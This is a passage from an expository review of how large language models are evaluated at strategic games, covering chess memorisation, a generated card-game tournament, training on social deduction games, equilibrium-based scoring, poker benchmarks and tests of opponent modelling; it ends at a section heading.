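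Chess allows a better comparison because its rules apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compared 500 common opening positions with 500 reached by random moves and 500 boards with randomly placed pieces. The table shows how often two models suggested an illegal move at their lowest reasoning settings.

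| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common opening | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Randomly placed pieces | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rise in illegal moves is stronger evidence than the fall in move quality. Random boards may be harder to play well, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge, but the rules are the same on all of them. The illegal moves suggest that in openings the models were relying partly on familiar patterns and not checking every move against the rules. The researchers also counted unreadable answers as illegal moves, so some of Claude's errors were about notation.

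Reasoning helped, but GPT-5 with moderate reasoning still lost about three pawns' value per move on random boards, compared with about a tenth of a pawn in common openings. Each illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns. Chess has no hidden information, so these results concern recall and rule-following, not how models reason about other players' beliefs.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason, based on tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models faced opponents they could not have met in training. Each model played in a recognisable style, and its written explanations referred to what the opponent had done. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can do well against many unfamiliar opponents by using a famous rule such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Different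 styles can come from different training, and a model's explanation may not describe how it chose its move. Repeating the tournament with altered payoffs would have tested the claim more directly.

### A tournament of new games

The GENSTRAT tournament uses no famous games. Shadarevian and colleagues had twelve models play 50 of the card games their program had generated. Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. The full tournament had 40,412 matches.

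Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who their opponent was. The researchers played every deal twice with the seats swapped, so neither model gained from better cards or a better seat.

The researchers scored each match by its margin, which is one player's gain minus the other's. A player who wins 3 chips from the opponent has a margin of 6. They gave each model a rating so that the difference between two ratings predicts the average margin between those models. GPT-6 Astra's rating is 3.28 above Llama 3.3 70B's, which predicts a margin of 3.28 chips per game, and the actual margin was 3.20. The table shows the top four and bottom three models on all 50 games, with 95% intervals.

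| Model | All 50 games | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | +1.52 (0.95 to 2.09) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | +1.22 (0.88 to 1.57) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | +0.74 (−0.23 to 1.55) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | +1.28 (0.96 to 1.59) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 (−0.56 to −0.39) | −1.07 (−1.41 to −0.74) |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | −1.22 (−1.62 to −0.83) |
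| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | −4.05 (−4.46 to −3.61) |

The top four are too close to rank reliably. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from the September group, have especially wide intervals because each faced only a few of the other models. The order also changed in places when the researchers counted wins instead of chips, because some models won often but by small amounts.

The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as wide on the eight hardest games as on all 50. Part of the increase came from larger stakes. If a game doubles every bet, the gap in chips doubles even if the models play the same way. After Shadarevian and colleagues adjusted for how much results vary under random play, the gap was 1.35 times as wide. When they used the variation in the models' own results instead, it was only 1.12 times as wide. That second adjustment is strict, because differences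 in skill also add to the variation.

The way they chose the eight games is another reason for caution. Their difficulty score gives more weight to the features on which the models' results differed most, so it tends to pick games that separate the models. But when they chose games by temporal contingency alone, without looking at the models' results, the gap was still 1.6 times as wide in chips. Llama's poor results don't explain the widening either, since without Llama the gap between the best and worst models still grows from 1.27 chips to 2.74.

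### Does knowing poker explain the ranking?

Shadarevian and colleagues next tested whether the ranking held in other games. They generated ten new games and recorded their predictions before any model played them. They also used ten generated card games without betting and built six games of other kinds, including a board game with hidden pieces, a market and a contract negotiation.

| Games | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
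|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Six games of other kinds, taken singly | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| Six games of other kinds, combined | 0.95 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. These correlations cover only ten models of very different ability, which makes high values easier to get. Two rankings can correlate strongly because both place the strong models above the weak ones, even if they order the models within each group differently. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came first in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three new card games.

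Rankings could also be similar across games because some models are better at everything. The researchers checked for this by controlling for scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. The correlation between the 50-game ranking and the six other games was still 0.90, though the interval ran from 0.34 to 1.00. This suggests that something besides general popularity carries over between games. But LMArena is a poor measure of reasoning ability, since people may prefer an answer for its style. Controlling for scores on difficult mathematics problems would be a tougher test of whether the shared skill is specific to strategy.

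The researchers also looked for signs that models were winning by recalling poker. They measured each game's distance from Kuhn poker and from Leduc poker, a slightly larger game that researchers often use. If strong models led because they remembered poker strategies, their lead should be largest in the games most like poker. Distance from poker made no clear difference to how strongly a game reproduced the ranking when the five complexity axes were held fixed. Without that adjustment, the leading models' advantage grew with distance.

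This is good evidence that remembered poker strategies don't explain the ranking, but weaker evidence about how much the models have memorised. All 50 games came from the generator, so the comparison covers games that resemble poker but not poker itself. Because the models played one another, anything they all remembered equally well would also have little effect on their ratings. For example, if all twelve models had memorised Kuhn's solution, they would break even with each other at Kuhn poker, and you couldn't tell from their ratings that they had memorised it.

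The high correlations with other new games show that results on one set of new games predict results on another, but they don't show that famous games give misleading rankings. To find out whether memorisation distorts rankings, the researchers would need to run the same tournament with well-known games and compare the two rankings. If they matched, a famous game would be good enough for ranking models, although its scores could still exaggerate how well the models would play a new game.

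The stronger reason to generate games in these results is that generation can supply harder ones. Among the 50 games, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.0 chips in the third with the most temporal contingency and 1.8 chips in the third with the least. As models improve and easy games stop separating them, researchers can generate more games that still do.

### Training on the games

A model can become familiar with a game through practice even if the game was missing from its original training data. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on three games with secret teams and tested them on three others. One of the training games was Werewolves, in which two hidden werewolves try to survive while the villagers talk and vote on whom to execute.

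They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the moves of winning players. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding team wins and penalising losses. During this stage it controlled one player, while copies of the earlier model played its teammates and a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, played the opposing team. The table shows its win rates against Gemma.

| Player | Three trained games | Three held-out games |
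|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With strategy guides written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitating winners | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 steps | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| *GPT-5-mini, for comparison* | 64.4% | 56.1% |

Imitation helped only on the games it covered, while reinforcement learning also helped on the held-out ones. With further training, the model got better at the practised games but worse at the held-out ones. By 240 steps, its messages in the practised games had become formulaic, and it was making more invalid moves in the held-out games.

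The 54.4% figure is probably too optimistic, because He and colleagues reported the main run at the point where it did best on the held-out games. A second full training run reached 81.4% on the trained games but only 38.1% on the held-out ones, about the same as the untrained model. Ten shorter runs, tested at a fixed point, averaged 45.8% on the held-out games. A typical gain on new games may therefore be closer to 7 percentage points than 16.

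Part of the improvement was also specific to the opponent. The trained model had learned ways of deceiving that worked on Gemma but not on Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never faced. Across all six games, it won more often against Gemma both when it had to find the hidden players and when it was one of them. Against Qwen, its win rate when searching rose from 40.8% after imitation to 57.2% after reinforcement learning, but its win rate when hiding stayed at 37.5%.

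*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also reports that its trained player succeeded against new opponents when on the werewolf-hunting side, winning between 72% and 96% of its games depending on which model played the wolves. The study trained the player directly to work out other players' roles and influence their votes, and used win rate as a separate check.

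The best evidence that He and colleagues' model learned to identify hidden players comes from the held-out games, where the share of its votes that landed on a hidden player rose from 47% after imitation to 64% after reinforcement learning. This increase could come from better inference or better coordination. Copies of the same model filled every seat on its team, and they often repeated each other's accusations almost word for word. If one copy guessed correctly, the others could vote correctly just by repeating its accusation. Testing the model with unfamiliar teammates would help separate the two explanations.

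Training can also produce a more general skill. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on freshly generated payoff tables with two or three choices per player, alongside solutions from a program. Its success on games with five choices rose from 2% to 61%, or to 33% counting only its first attempt. It could not have memorised the answers to the larger games. But all the games used the same format and called for the same kind of calculation, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at strategy in general.

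When a model has been trained this way, a high score on the practised games is weak evidence of how well it will play others. The smallest model from He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, beat Gemma in 80.8% of the practised games, while GPT-4o managed 58.1%. On the held-out games, Qwen3-1.7B won 36.7% and GPT-4o won 57.8%, so a leaderboard based only on the practised games would rank the two models in the wrong order for new games.

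*GIFT* (2026) trains models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and other textbook games, presented in many different wordings and settings. Changing a famous game's story is a weaker test for a model trained this way, because the new story may still follow a pattern the model has seen.

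## Can an equilibrium serve as the answer key?

A tournament can show which models play better than others, but not how well any of them plays, because a mistake they all share doesn't affect their ratings. In games small enough to solve, researchers can catch such mistakes by comparing the models' play with an equilibrium.

### Value, exploitability and regret

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium gives player 1 the same average payoff. Game theorists call this payoff the value of the game:

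*v* = max over *s* of [ min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) ]

Here *u*(*s*, *t*) is player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses strategy *s* and player 2 uses strategy *t*. Each of player 1's strategies has a worst-case expected payoff, and the value is the highest of these. In Kuhn poker, the value for the player who moves first is −1/18 of a chip.

Exploitability applies to a whole strategy. It is the gap between the value of the game and what the strategy earns against an opponent who knows it and plays the best response:

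exploitability(*s*) = *v* − min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*)

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Regret applies to a single decision:

regret(*a*) = max over *a′* of *Q*(*a′*) − *Q*(*a*)

*Q*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, given what the player knows, if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the game.

A strategy can have no regret at any decision and still be exploitable. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker folds every queen when the opponent bets, but otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. Against an equilibrium opponent, calling and folding with a queen are worth the same, so each fold has zero regret. But an opponent who notices the habit can bluff with every jack. At equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1 chip when holding the jack. Against this habit, a bluff wins 1 chip if the second player has the queen and loses 2 if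 the second player has the king, for an average loss of 1/2 chip. The first player has the jack in a third of hands and so gains 1/6 of a chip per hand, which is the exploitability of always folding the queen.

For the same reason, a model's losses to an equilibrium opponent are only a lower bound on what a better-informed opponent could win from it. Someone who always plays Rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium player of Rock, Paper, Scissors, but loses every round to someone who always plays Paper.

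### Solving a small game

One way to solve a game is to list every complete plan each player could follow, but the list quickly becomes too long. In Strategic Claim, the bluffing game with secret numbers from 1 to 6, a plan for one round must give a claim and a challenge threshold for each number, so there are about 85 million possible plans.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun avoided this list by using the sequence form, which assigns probabilities to a player's sequences of moves instead of to complete plans. In Strategic Claim, a sequence is a claim and a threshold chosen with a particular number, and each player has only 147 sequences. A standard solver then searches for probabilities at which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

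For larger games, researchers often use counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which approaches an equilibrium by repeated practice:

1. At every decision, the program starts by giving each action the same probability.
2. It works through the game and calculates how much more or less each action would have earned than the current mix of actions. It gives more weight to situations that the cards and the opponent's play make likely.
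3. It adds these differences to a running total for each action.
4. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring any action whose total is negative.
5. After many rounds, it averages the strategies it has used. In two-player zero-sum games, this average gets closer and closer to an equilibrium.

Kingston and colleagues used a faster version called CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero. Their five games range from Kuhn poker, with 12 distinct situations in which a player must decide, to one-die Liar's Dice, with 24,576. In each game, the exploitability of their solution was at most 0.013% of the largest payoff.

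### The solution to Strategic Claim

In Strategic Claim, the higher claim earns 3 points and a tie earns each player 1, while a challenge moves 4 points from a bluffer to the challenger or 2 points from the challenger to an honest player. The equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun found has these claims:

| Secret number | Claim at equilibrium | Average points from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or 6, equally often | 1/4 |
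| 2 | 3 or 4, equally often | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 4 | 11/8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5/2 |
| 6 | 6 | 29/8 |

Each player also sets a threshold of 4, 5 or 6 with probability 3/16 each, and never challenges (a threshold of 7) with probability 7/16.

You can check by hand that neither player gains by changing strategy. Suppose your opponent claims a 6. An opponent with a real 6, which has a chance of 1/6, always makes this claim. An opponent with a 1 makes it half the time, which has a chance of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. By Bayes' rule:

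P(bluff | claim of 6) = (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3

A challenge breaks even at exactly this chance (1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0). The same calculation gives 1/3 for claims of 3, 4 and 5, so no other threshold does better.

Now suppose you have a 1. Your opponent claims 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often. A claim of 6 beats three-quarters of these and ties with the rest, which earns 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/2 points on average before challenges. The opponent challenges it whenever their threshold is 6 or lower, which happens with probability 9/16. Each challenge lowers your score by 4 points, so the average loss is 9/4, leaving 1/4 of a point. Claims of 3, 4 and 5 also earn 1/4 on average. An honest claim of 1 earns nothing, because the opponent always claims more.

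The opponent's thresholds therefore make all four bluffs equally good, which is a problem for anyone marking individual claims. If players with a 1 claimed 3 or 4 and players with a 2 claimed 5 or 6, that would be an equilibrium too. Pechon-Elkins and Chun do not say their solution is unique. A player with a 3 also earns 1/4 of a point on average from either an honest claim or a bluff, so a single bluff with a 3 loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent.

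### A target from the wrong game

At this equilibrium, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a higher number. Their bluffing rate is therefore 1/3 across all six numbers but 2/3 across the numbers up to 3. Pechon-Elkins and Chun measured how often models bluffed with numbers up to 3, so the correct comparison is 2/3.

The first release of their study used a target of 0.340 instead, derived from payoffs that differed from those in the game the models played. For example, catching a bluff earned 3 points instead of 4. Under those payoffs, players bluffed with probability 2/7 when they had a 1, 1/3 when they had a 2 and 2/5 when they had a 3, which averages 0.340.

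The first release reported that the models' bluffing settled within 4% of this target. The recorded rate in the last two rounds was 0.344, but the models had not chosen many of the recorded moves. Among their actual answers, the rate was 0.515, about three-quarters of the correct target. The old target is also close to the equilibrium's overall rate of 1/3, but this does not confirm it, because the overall rate covers all six numbers.

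The strategy behind the old target was far from an equilibrium in the real game, so a model that matched the target perfectly could have been easy to beat. The strategy always challenged claims of 5 and 6 and never challenged a 4. An opponent who knew this could safely claim 4 with any lower number and challenge only claims of 6, about half of which were bluffs. This would earn about 1.05 extra points per round, compared with the 1.375 points each player averages at equilibrium.

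### GENSTRAT's 27 solved games

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 card games in their tournament, 26 exactly and one with a negligible error. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against equilibrium strategies, playing each deal from both seats. The five leading models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal (0.46 to 1.32).

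The researchers also calculated the regret of 66,306 decisions that models made in the tournament, across 24 of the solved games. On the easiest third of the games, the leading models chose a zero-regret action 98% of the time and the weakest models 89%. On the hardest third, the figures fell to 93% and 69%. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 99.1% overall and at least 98.6% in each third of the games.

Many decisions had more than one good move, so these high shares don't mean that the models nearly always found the only one. In about 29,000 of the decisions, at least one move that an equilibrium player would never make was just as good as the moves it would make. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose different moves in a solved game, both moves were optimal 83% of the time. The researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third, so the result for that third is less representative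 than it sounds.

Many equilibrium strategies require a player to choose at random, such as bluffing with a jack one time in three. To test whether models do this, Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times for each situation where the equilibrium calls for a random choice. The strongest models nearly always gave whichever answer an equilibrium player would give more often. GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9% of these situations.

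The researchers conclude that no model randomises as an equilibrium player would, but by their own measure GPT-5.4 comes close. They calculated the share of probability a model would have to move between actions to match the equilibrium, after allowing for chance. For GPT-5.4 this was 0.07, with an interval that reached zero. Some of Google's models may be less rigid than they looked, because the researchers called them with a fixed random seed, which made their ten answers identical.

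Predictable choices give an opponent surprisingly little advantage in these games. An opponent who knew what GPT-6 Astra would do in these situations could gain about 0.02 chips per deal, compared with 0.06 on average against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. But the calculation assumes that the models play the equilibrium strategy at every other decision, so it covers only one source of exploitability.

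### Scoring a belief and a move at every decision

Kingston and colleagues used their CFR+ solutions to score three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo) on eight properties at each decision. Some tests compare a model's play before and after a change that should not affect it, such as renaming the moves or rescaling the payoffs. Five tests use the equilibrium, including those that check whether the model's stated belief is accurate and whether its move fits that belief.

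The researchers measured the distance between each stated belief and the correct probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Without memory of earlier hands, the models averaged 0.250 to 0.288. Always calling every possibility equally likely would have scored about 0.35. Never changing the starting probabilities would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23 across all the study's runs. The models' updates therefore left them further from the equilibrium answer than not updating at all.

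The models' moves were a best response to their own stated beliefs between 39% and 53% of the time, which is poor given that random moves would be a best response 36% to 38% of the time. The random rate is high because many of these decisions offer only a few moves, and several may be equally good. In Liar's Dice, which has up to 12 legal moves, a random move would be a best response only 12% of the time.

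Some models also ignored the situation they were in. In Kuhn poker, OLMo's move depended on its seat and on which moves were legal, but not on its card, so any match between its move and its stated belief was a coincidence. When Kingston and colleagues looked only at cases where play mostly responded to the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo did slightly worse than chance.

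These results depend partly on the settings. The models had been giving their single most likely answer each time. With a little randomness added, the move never varied with the situation in 5 of the 46 combinations of model, game and opponent, down from 16. The findings about beliefs barely changed. The models also gave their moves and beliefs in response to separate prompts, and only the prompt about beliefs told them to assume an unexploitable opponent. A mismatch between moves and beliefs may therefore reflect different assumptions about the opponent.

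One of the real opponents also bet at every opportunity, so its bets revealed nothing about its cards. A model that kept its starting estimate of those cards for this reason would be right, but the scoring would count the estimate as an error because an equilibrium player's bets do carry information.

### Poker at full size

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em is far too large to solve exactly. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that the game tree has more than 10^164 positions and that Libratus needed over 15 million processor-core hours to reach superhuman play. Researchers can still test models against a program that plays close to an equilibrium.

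In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. This program had earlier beaten Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand, and a strong professional typically wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

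Luck has a large effect on poker results, so Provost and colleagues used a method called AIVAT to correct for it without favouring either player. AIVAT gives the same precision with a tenth as many hands. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations.

| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
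| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| *Always folding or checking* | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| *Random moves* | −284.9 ± 30.0 |

The top three are too close to rank. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. The newer models lost far less, but still lost heavily. Some of their losses had nothing to do with strategy. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by getting wrong whether its two cards shared a suit.

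Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of strategic mistake. An expected-value mistake is a move that loses chips even against an equilibrium opponent. A frequency mistake is a move that an equilibrium player sometimes makes, but that the model makes too often or too rarely. For example, when the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with the very best starting hands. An observant opponent could recognise these hands and fold. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to individual opponents, so the benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes, and the models are probably much more exploitable than their losses suggest.

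In May 2026, Li and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to the same program when given an ordinary prompt and 5.7 when given expert guidance. In the guided games, another program identified the situation at each decision and gave the model advice written by experienced players. Li and colleagues conclude that models already know much of the strategy but struggle to choose the right principle for the situation. The advice also included tables of how often to play each starting hand, based on equilibrium play, so some of the improvement came from giving the model part of the answer key.

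### Can one number measure rationality?

Real players make mistakes, and small mistakes tend to be more common than costly ones. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, builds this into the theory. In its usual form, a player chooses action *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*a′*))

where *U*(*a*) is the action's expected payoff and the sum covers all available actions. The parameter λ controls how strongly payoffs affect choices. Suppose you hold a queen in Kuhn poker, and calling is worth 1/3 of a chip more than folding:

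| λ | Chance of calling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 97% |

At equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the others' actual play, including their mistakes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun give several reasons not to fit λ to a model's moves and treat the result as a rationality score.

λ depends on the units of payoff. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies every payoff by 100, so the same behaviour gives a λ one hundredth as large. λ also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Raising the temperature makes choices noisier and so can lower λ without changing the model's preferences. All the main games used a temperature of 1.0, so the data cannot separate the effect of temperature from that of the model's preferences.

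More basically, the researcher has to decide what the player is trying to maximise. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 99.5% of the time, yet its fitted λ was zero, the value for someone choosing at random. The formula for *U* combined the immediate payoff with a small allowance for later rounds, and higher values of λ fitted this steady cooperation worse. The fitted λ was zero because the formula described the model's choices poorly, not because the choices were random.

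The fits for Strategic Claim have a similar flaw. Their formula for *U* still used payoffs from the first release, and it estimated the chance of a challenge with a fixed rule instead of from each model's beliefs. GPT-4o-mini got the highest λ of the five models with usable data, although it bluffed least (11% of the time with numbers up to 3).

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested each theory on decisions they had left out of the fitting. For most models, quantal response was about as accurate as a coin toss at predicting whether they would bluff. Assuming that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate worked better. The equilibrium's average rate of 2/3 worked as well as the model's own rate for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3, which happened to bluff 73% and 63% of the time. But the equilibrium also predicts that players bluff with every 1 and 2 and never with a 3, and this was wrong for every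 model they could test. Claude Haiku bluffed most often with a 3, doing so 88% of the time, compared with 82% for a 2 and 50% for a 1.

### Several right answers, or none

Even a correctly solved game may have more than one right answer. In Kuhn poker, the first player has equilibrium strategies that bet the king always, never or at any frequency in between. If the answer key contains only the one that always bets the king, a player who follows the one that never does will look completely wrong while earning exactly the same amount. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their measures of distance from the reference strategy. Regret avoids it here because it compares payoffs, and betting and passing with the king are worth the same.

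An equilibrium may also give no useful answer in situations that its players never reach. To score such situations, Kingston and colleagues assumed that players occasionally make a random move by accident. In two of their games, this assumption made the reference strategy completely random in the situations they wanted to score, so they withheld the results.

In games that are not zero-sum, different equilibria can also give different payoffs. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is an example when players don't know which round is the last. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, and that after each round there is a probability *d* of another one. Cooperating earns 3 points per round. Defecting earns 5 points once and 1 point in each later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

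3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. Anyone who thinks another round is at least as likely as not can therefore cooperate at equilibrium. But if both players always defect, that is an equilibrium too, whatever the value of *d*. The models saw only the current round number, so nobody can say what value of *d* they should have assumed. The first release of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study judged the models by the standard for a game with a known end. The corrected version drops that comparison.

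Many games are too large to solve. Most of the 23 games that Shadarevian and colleagues left unsolved would not fit on one machine, and a partial search of one of the hardest visited millions of distinct situations. These large games also separate the models most, so exact answer keys are available mainly for games that separate them less. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, add that solvers of this kind usually don't scale to games with many players or very large sets of possible moves.

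Finally, an equilibrium player can earn less than another strategy would against people or models who don't follow the equilibrium, as with Gemma's bets in Kuhn poker. The loss can be much larger in a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the equilibrium strategy of always defecting earns 5 + 14 × 1 = 19 points, while always cooperating earns 45. People often cooperate early in experiments with a known last round, so an equilibrium player would miss most of the available points.

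One of GENSTRAT's games shows the same problem in a tournament. It has three cards, and the rules reveal who holds the queen, so a player who bets against the queen must have the jack or the king. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 worked out the equilibrium, in which a player bets every king and bluffs with 9 of every 13 jacks. Astra lost six chips on each bluff against Llama 3.3 70B, which always called with the queen. GPT-5.4 folded its queens, which happened to be right because the other models almost never bluffed. Although Astra ranked first overall, it finished 0.95 chips below the average model in this game.

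## How can a test tell modelling an opponent from playing well?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. A player who follows one can do well without using any information about the opponent, so a high score doesn't show that a language model has modelled its opponent.

Suppose you hold the queen in Kuhn poker and face a bet from someone who bets every jack and every king. The bet is equally likely to come from either card, so calling earns, on average, 1 chip more than folding. If you follow the equilibrium strategy, you call only one time in three and gain only 1/3 of a chip on average, so you have to call more often to win the rest.

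But a player who calls every bet out of habit would also earn the full chip. A second opponent, who bets only kings, exposes the habit:

| How you play the queen | Against bets with every jack and king | Against bets with kings only |
|---|---|---|
| Always call | +1 | −1 |
| Call one time in three | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| Always fold | 0 | 0 |
| Adapt to the opponent | +1 | 0 |

If you face the same number of bets from each of the two opponents, calling at any fixed rate breaks even on average, and only a player who treats them differently comes out ahead. A test therefore needs opponents against whom the best response differs, and enough hands for a player to tell them apart.

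Researchers can also change the evidence a player sees, or ask the player what it believes. Each method rules out only some explanations of good play.

| Method | What it can show | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents with different fixed habits | Play changes with the opponent | Counting past moves |
| An opponent who changes habits midway | The player drops an outdated estimate | Copying whatever worked last round |
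| Signals removed or scrambled | Play depends on the evidence | Reacting to any change in the prompt |
| Scoring stated beliefs | The beliefs are accurate | Beliefs that never affect a move |
| Comparing beliefs with moves | The two agree | A default move that happens to fit |

### Opponents with habits

Riemer and colleagues propose measuring how much adapting to an opponent helps in a game. They take the best strategy against one opponent, use it against another from the same group, and calculate how much it loses compared with the best response to the second opponent. The average loss is 1 point per round in Rock, Paper, Scissors against players who always make the same move, and half a chip per decision in the Kuhn example.

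A player can beat a weak opponent without modelling it, because equilibrium play profits from blunders such as folding a king. Some games avoid this problem. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, so a player can only keep winning more than it loses by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used a hide-and-seek game with the same property. Two players choose between two options at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and the hider wins one if they differ. A match lasts 50 rounds. A player who chooses by flipping a coin averages zero against any opponent.

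In one test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played against a program that models how other players learn. As seeker, it lost an average of 13.5 points per match before being trained on good moves from recorded games, and won an average of 2.3 afterward. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. Choosing moves by coin flip would have done about as well. Over 20 matches, luck alone typically moves a coin-flipper's average by about 1.6 points. The model may have become harder to predict rather than better at reading its opponent.

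Another model, trained by reinforcement learning, averaged +38.3 as seeker against an opponent that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one. Beating that opponent only requires remembering the previous round. The model roughly broke even against the opponent that models learning (+1.0) and lost to GPT-5.4 (−8.6).

An opponent close to equilibrium is also a poor test, because it has few habits to exploit. *Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-4 to describe its opponent's habits in Leduc poker, guess the opponent's card and consider how its own play looked to the opponent. Over 100 hands, GPT-4 won 142 chips from a program that always called, but lost 22 to one that played close to equilibrium.

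GPT-4 lost 72 chips to a third program, trained through self-play, when it played without the prompts about the opponent. It lost 26 when it considered the opponent's habits and won 24 when it also considered the opponent's view of its own play. You would expect this pattern if modelling the opponent helped. But a player could win or lose as many as 14 chips in one hand, so 100 hands are too few to be confident about the smaller differences. GPT-4 also saw the opponent's card after every hand, which made habits much easier to spot.

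### Disclosed and hidden opponents

A model may fail to exploit an opponent because it has not worked out how the opponent plays, or because it cannot find a good response. One way to separate these problems is to tell the model exactly how its opponent plays.

Shadarevian and colleagues did this with GENSTRAT's generated card games. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B wrote programs to play both seats in 20 of the games. In the disclosed condition, a model received its opponent's program and a plain-language description of it. In the hidden condition, it received only the rules.

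Disclosure raised a model's margin by 0.72 chips per game on the same deals (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30). All three models tested in both conditions did better with disclosure, but only GPT-5.4's gain, of 0.87 chips, was clearly above zero.

On five of the games, the researchers also calculated the best and worst possible responses to each program. They then scored the models by efficiency:

efficiency = (model's result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

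| Model | Disclosed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Luck in the deals can push a score slightly above 1. Given a full description of the opponent, four of the five models could play close to the best response. Llama could not, so missing information is not its only problem.

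The hidden scores are weaker evidence about opponent modelling, because each match was a single deal and gave the models almost nothing to learn from. A score of 0.81 may mostly reflect generally sound play. In the Kuhn example, a player who knows nothing about the opponent and calls with one queen in three has an efficiency of 1/3 against the opponent who bets every jack and king, and 2/3 against the one who bets only kings. It would therefore be useful to compare the models' scores with the efficiency of an equilibrium player against the same programs.

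*AlphaExploitem* (2026), about a poker program trained to exploit weak play, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. A score of 1 means winning as much as any strategy could from a given opponent, and 0 means doing no better than baseline play.

Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a model could work out its opponent over repeated play. To test that, they could let a model play the same hidden program many times and see how far its efficiency rises towards the score it gets when the program is disclosed.

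### Changing the opponent or the signals

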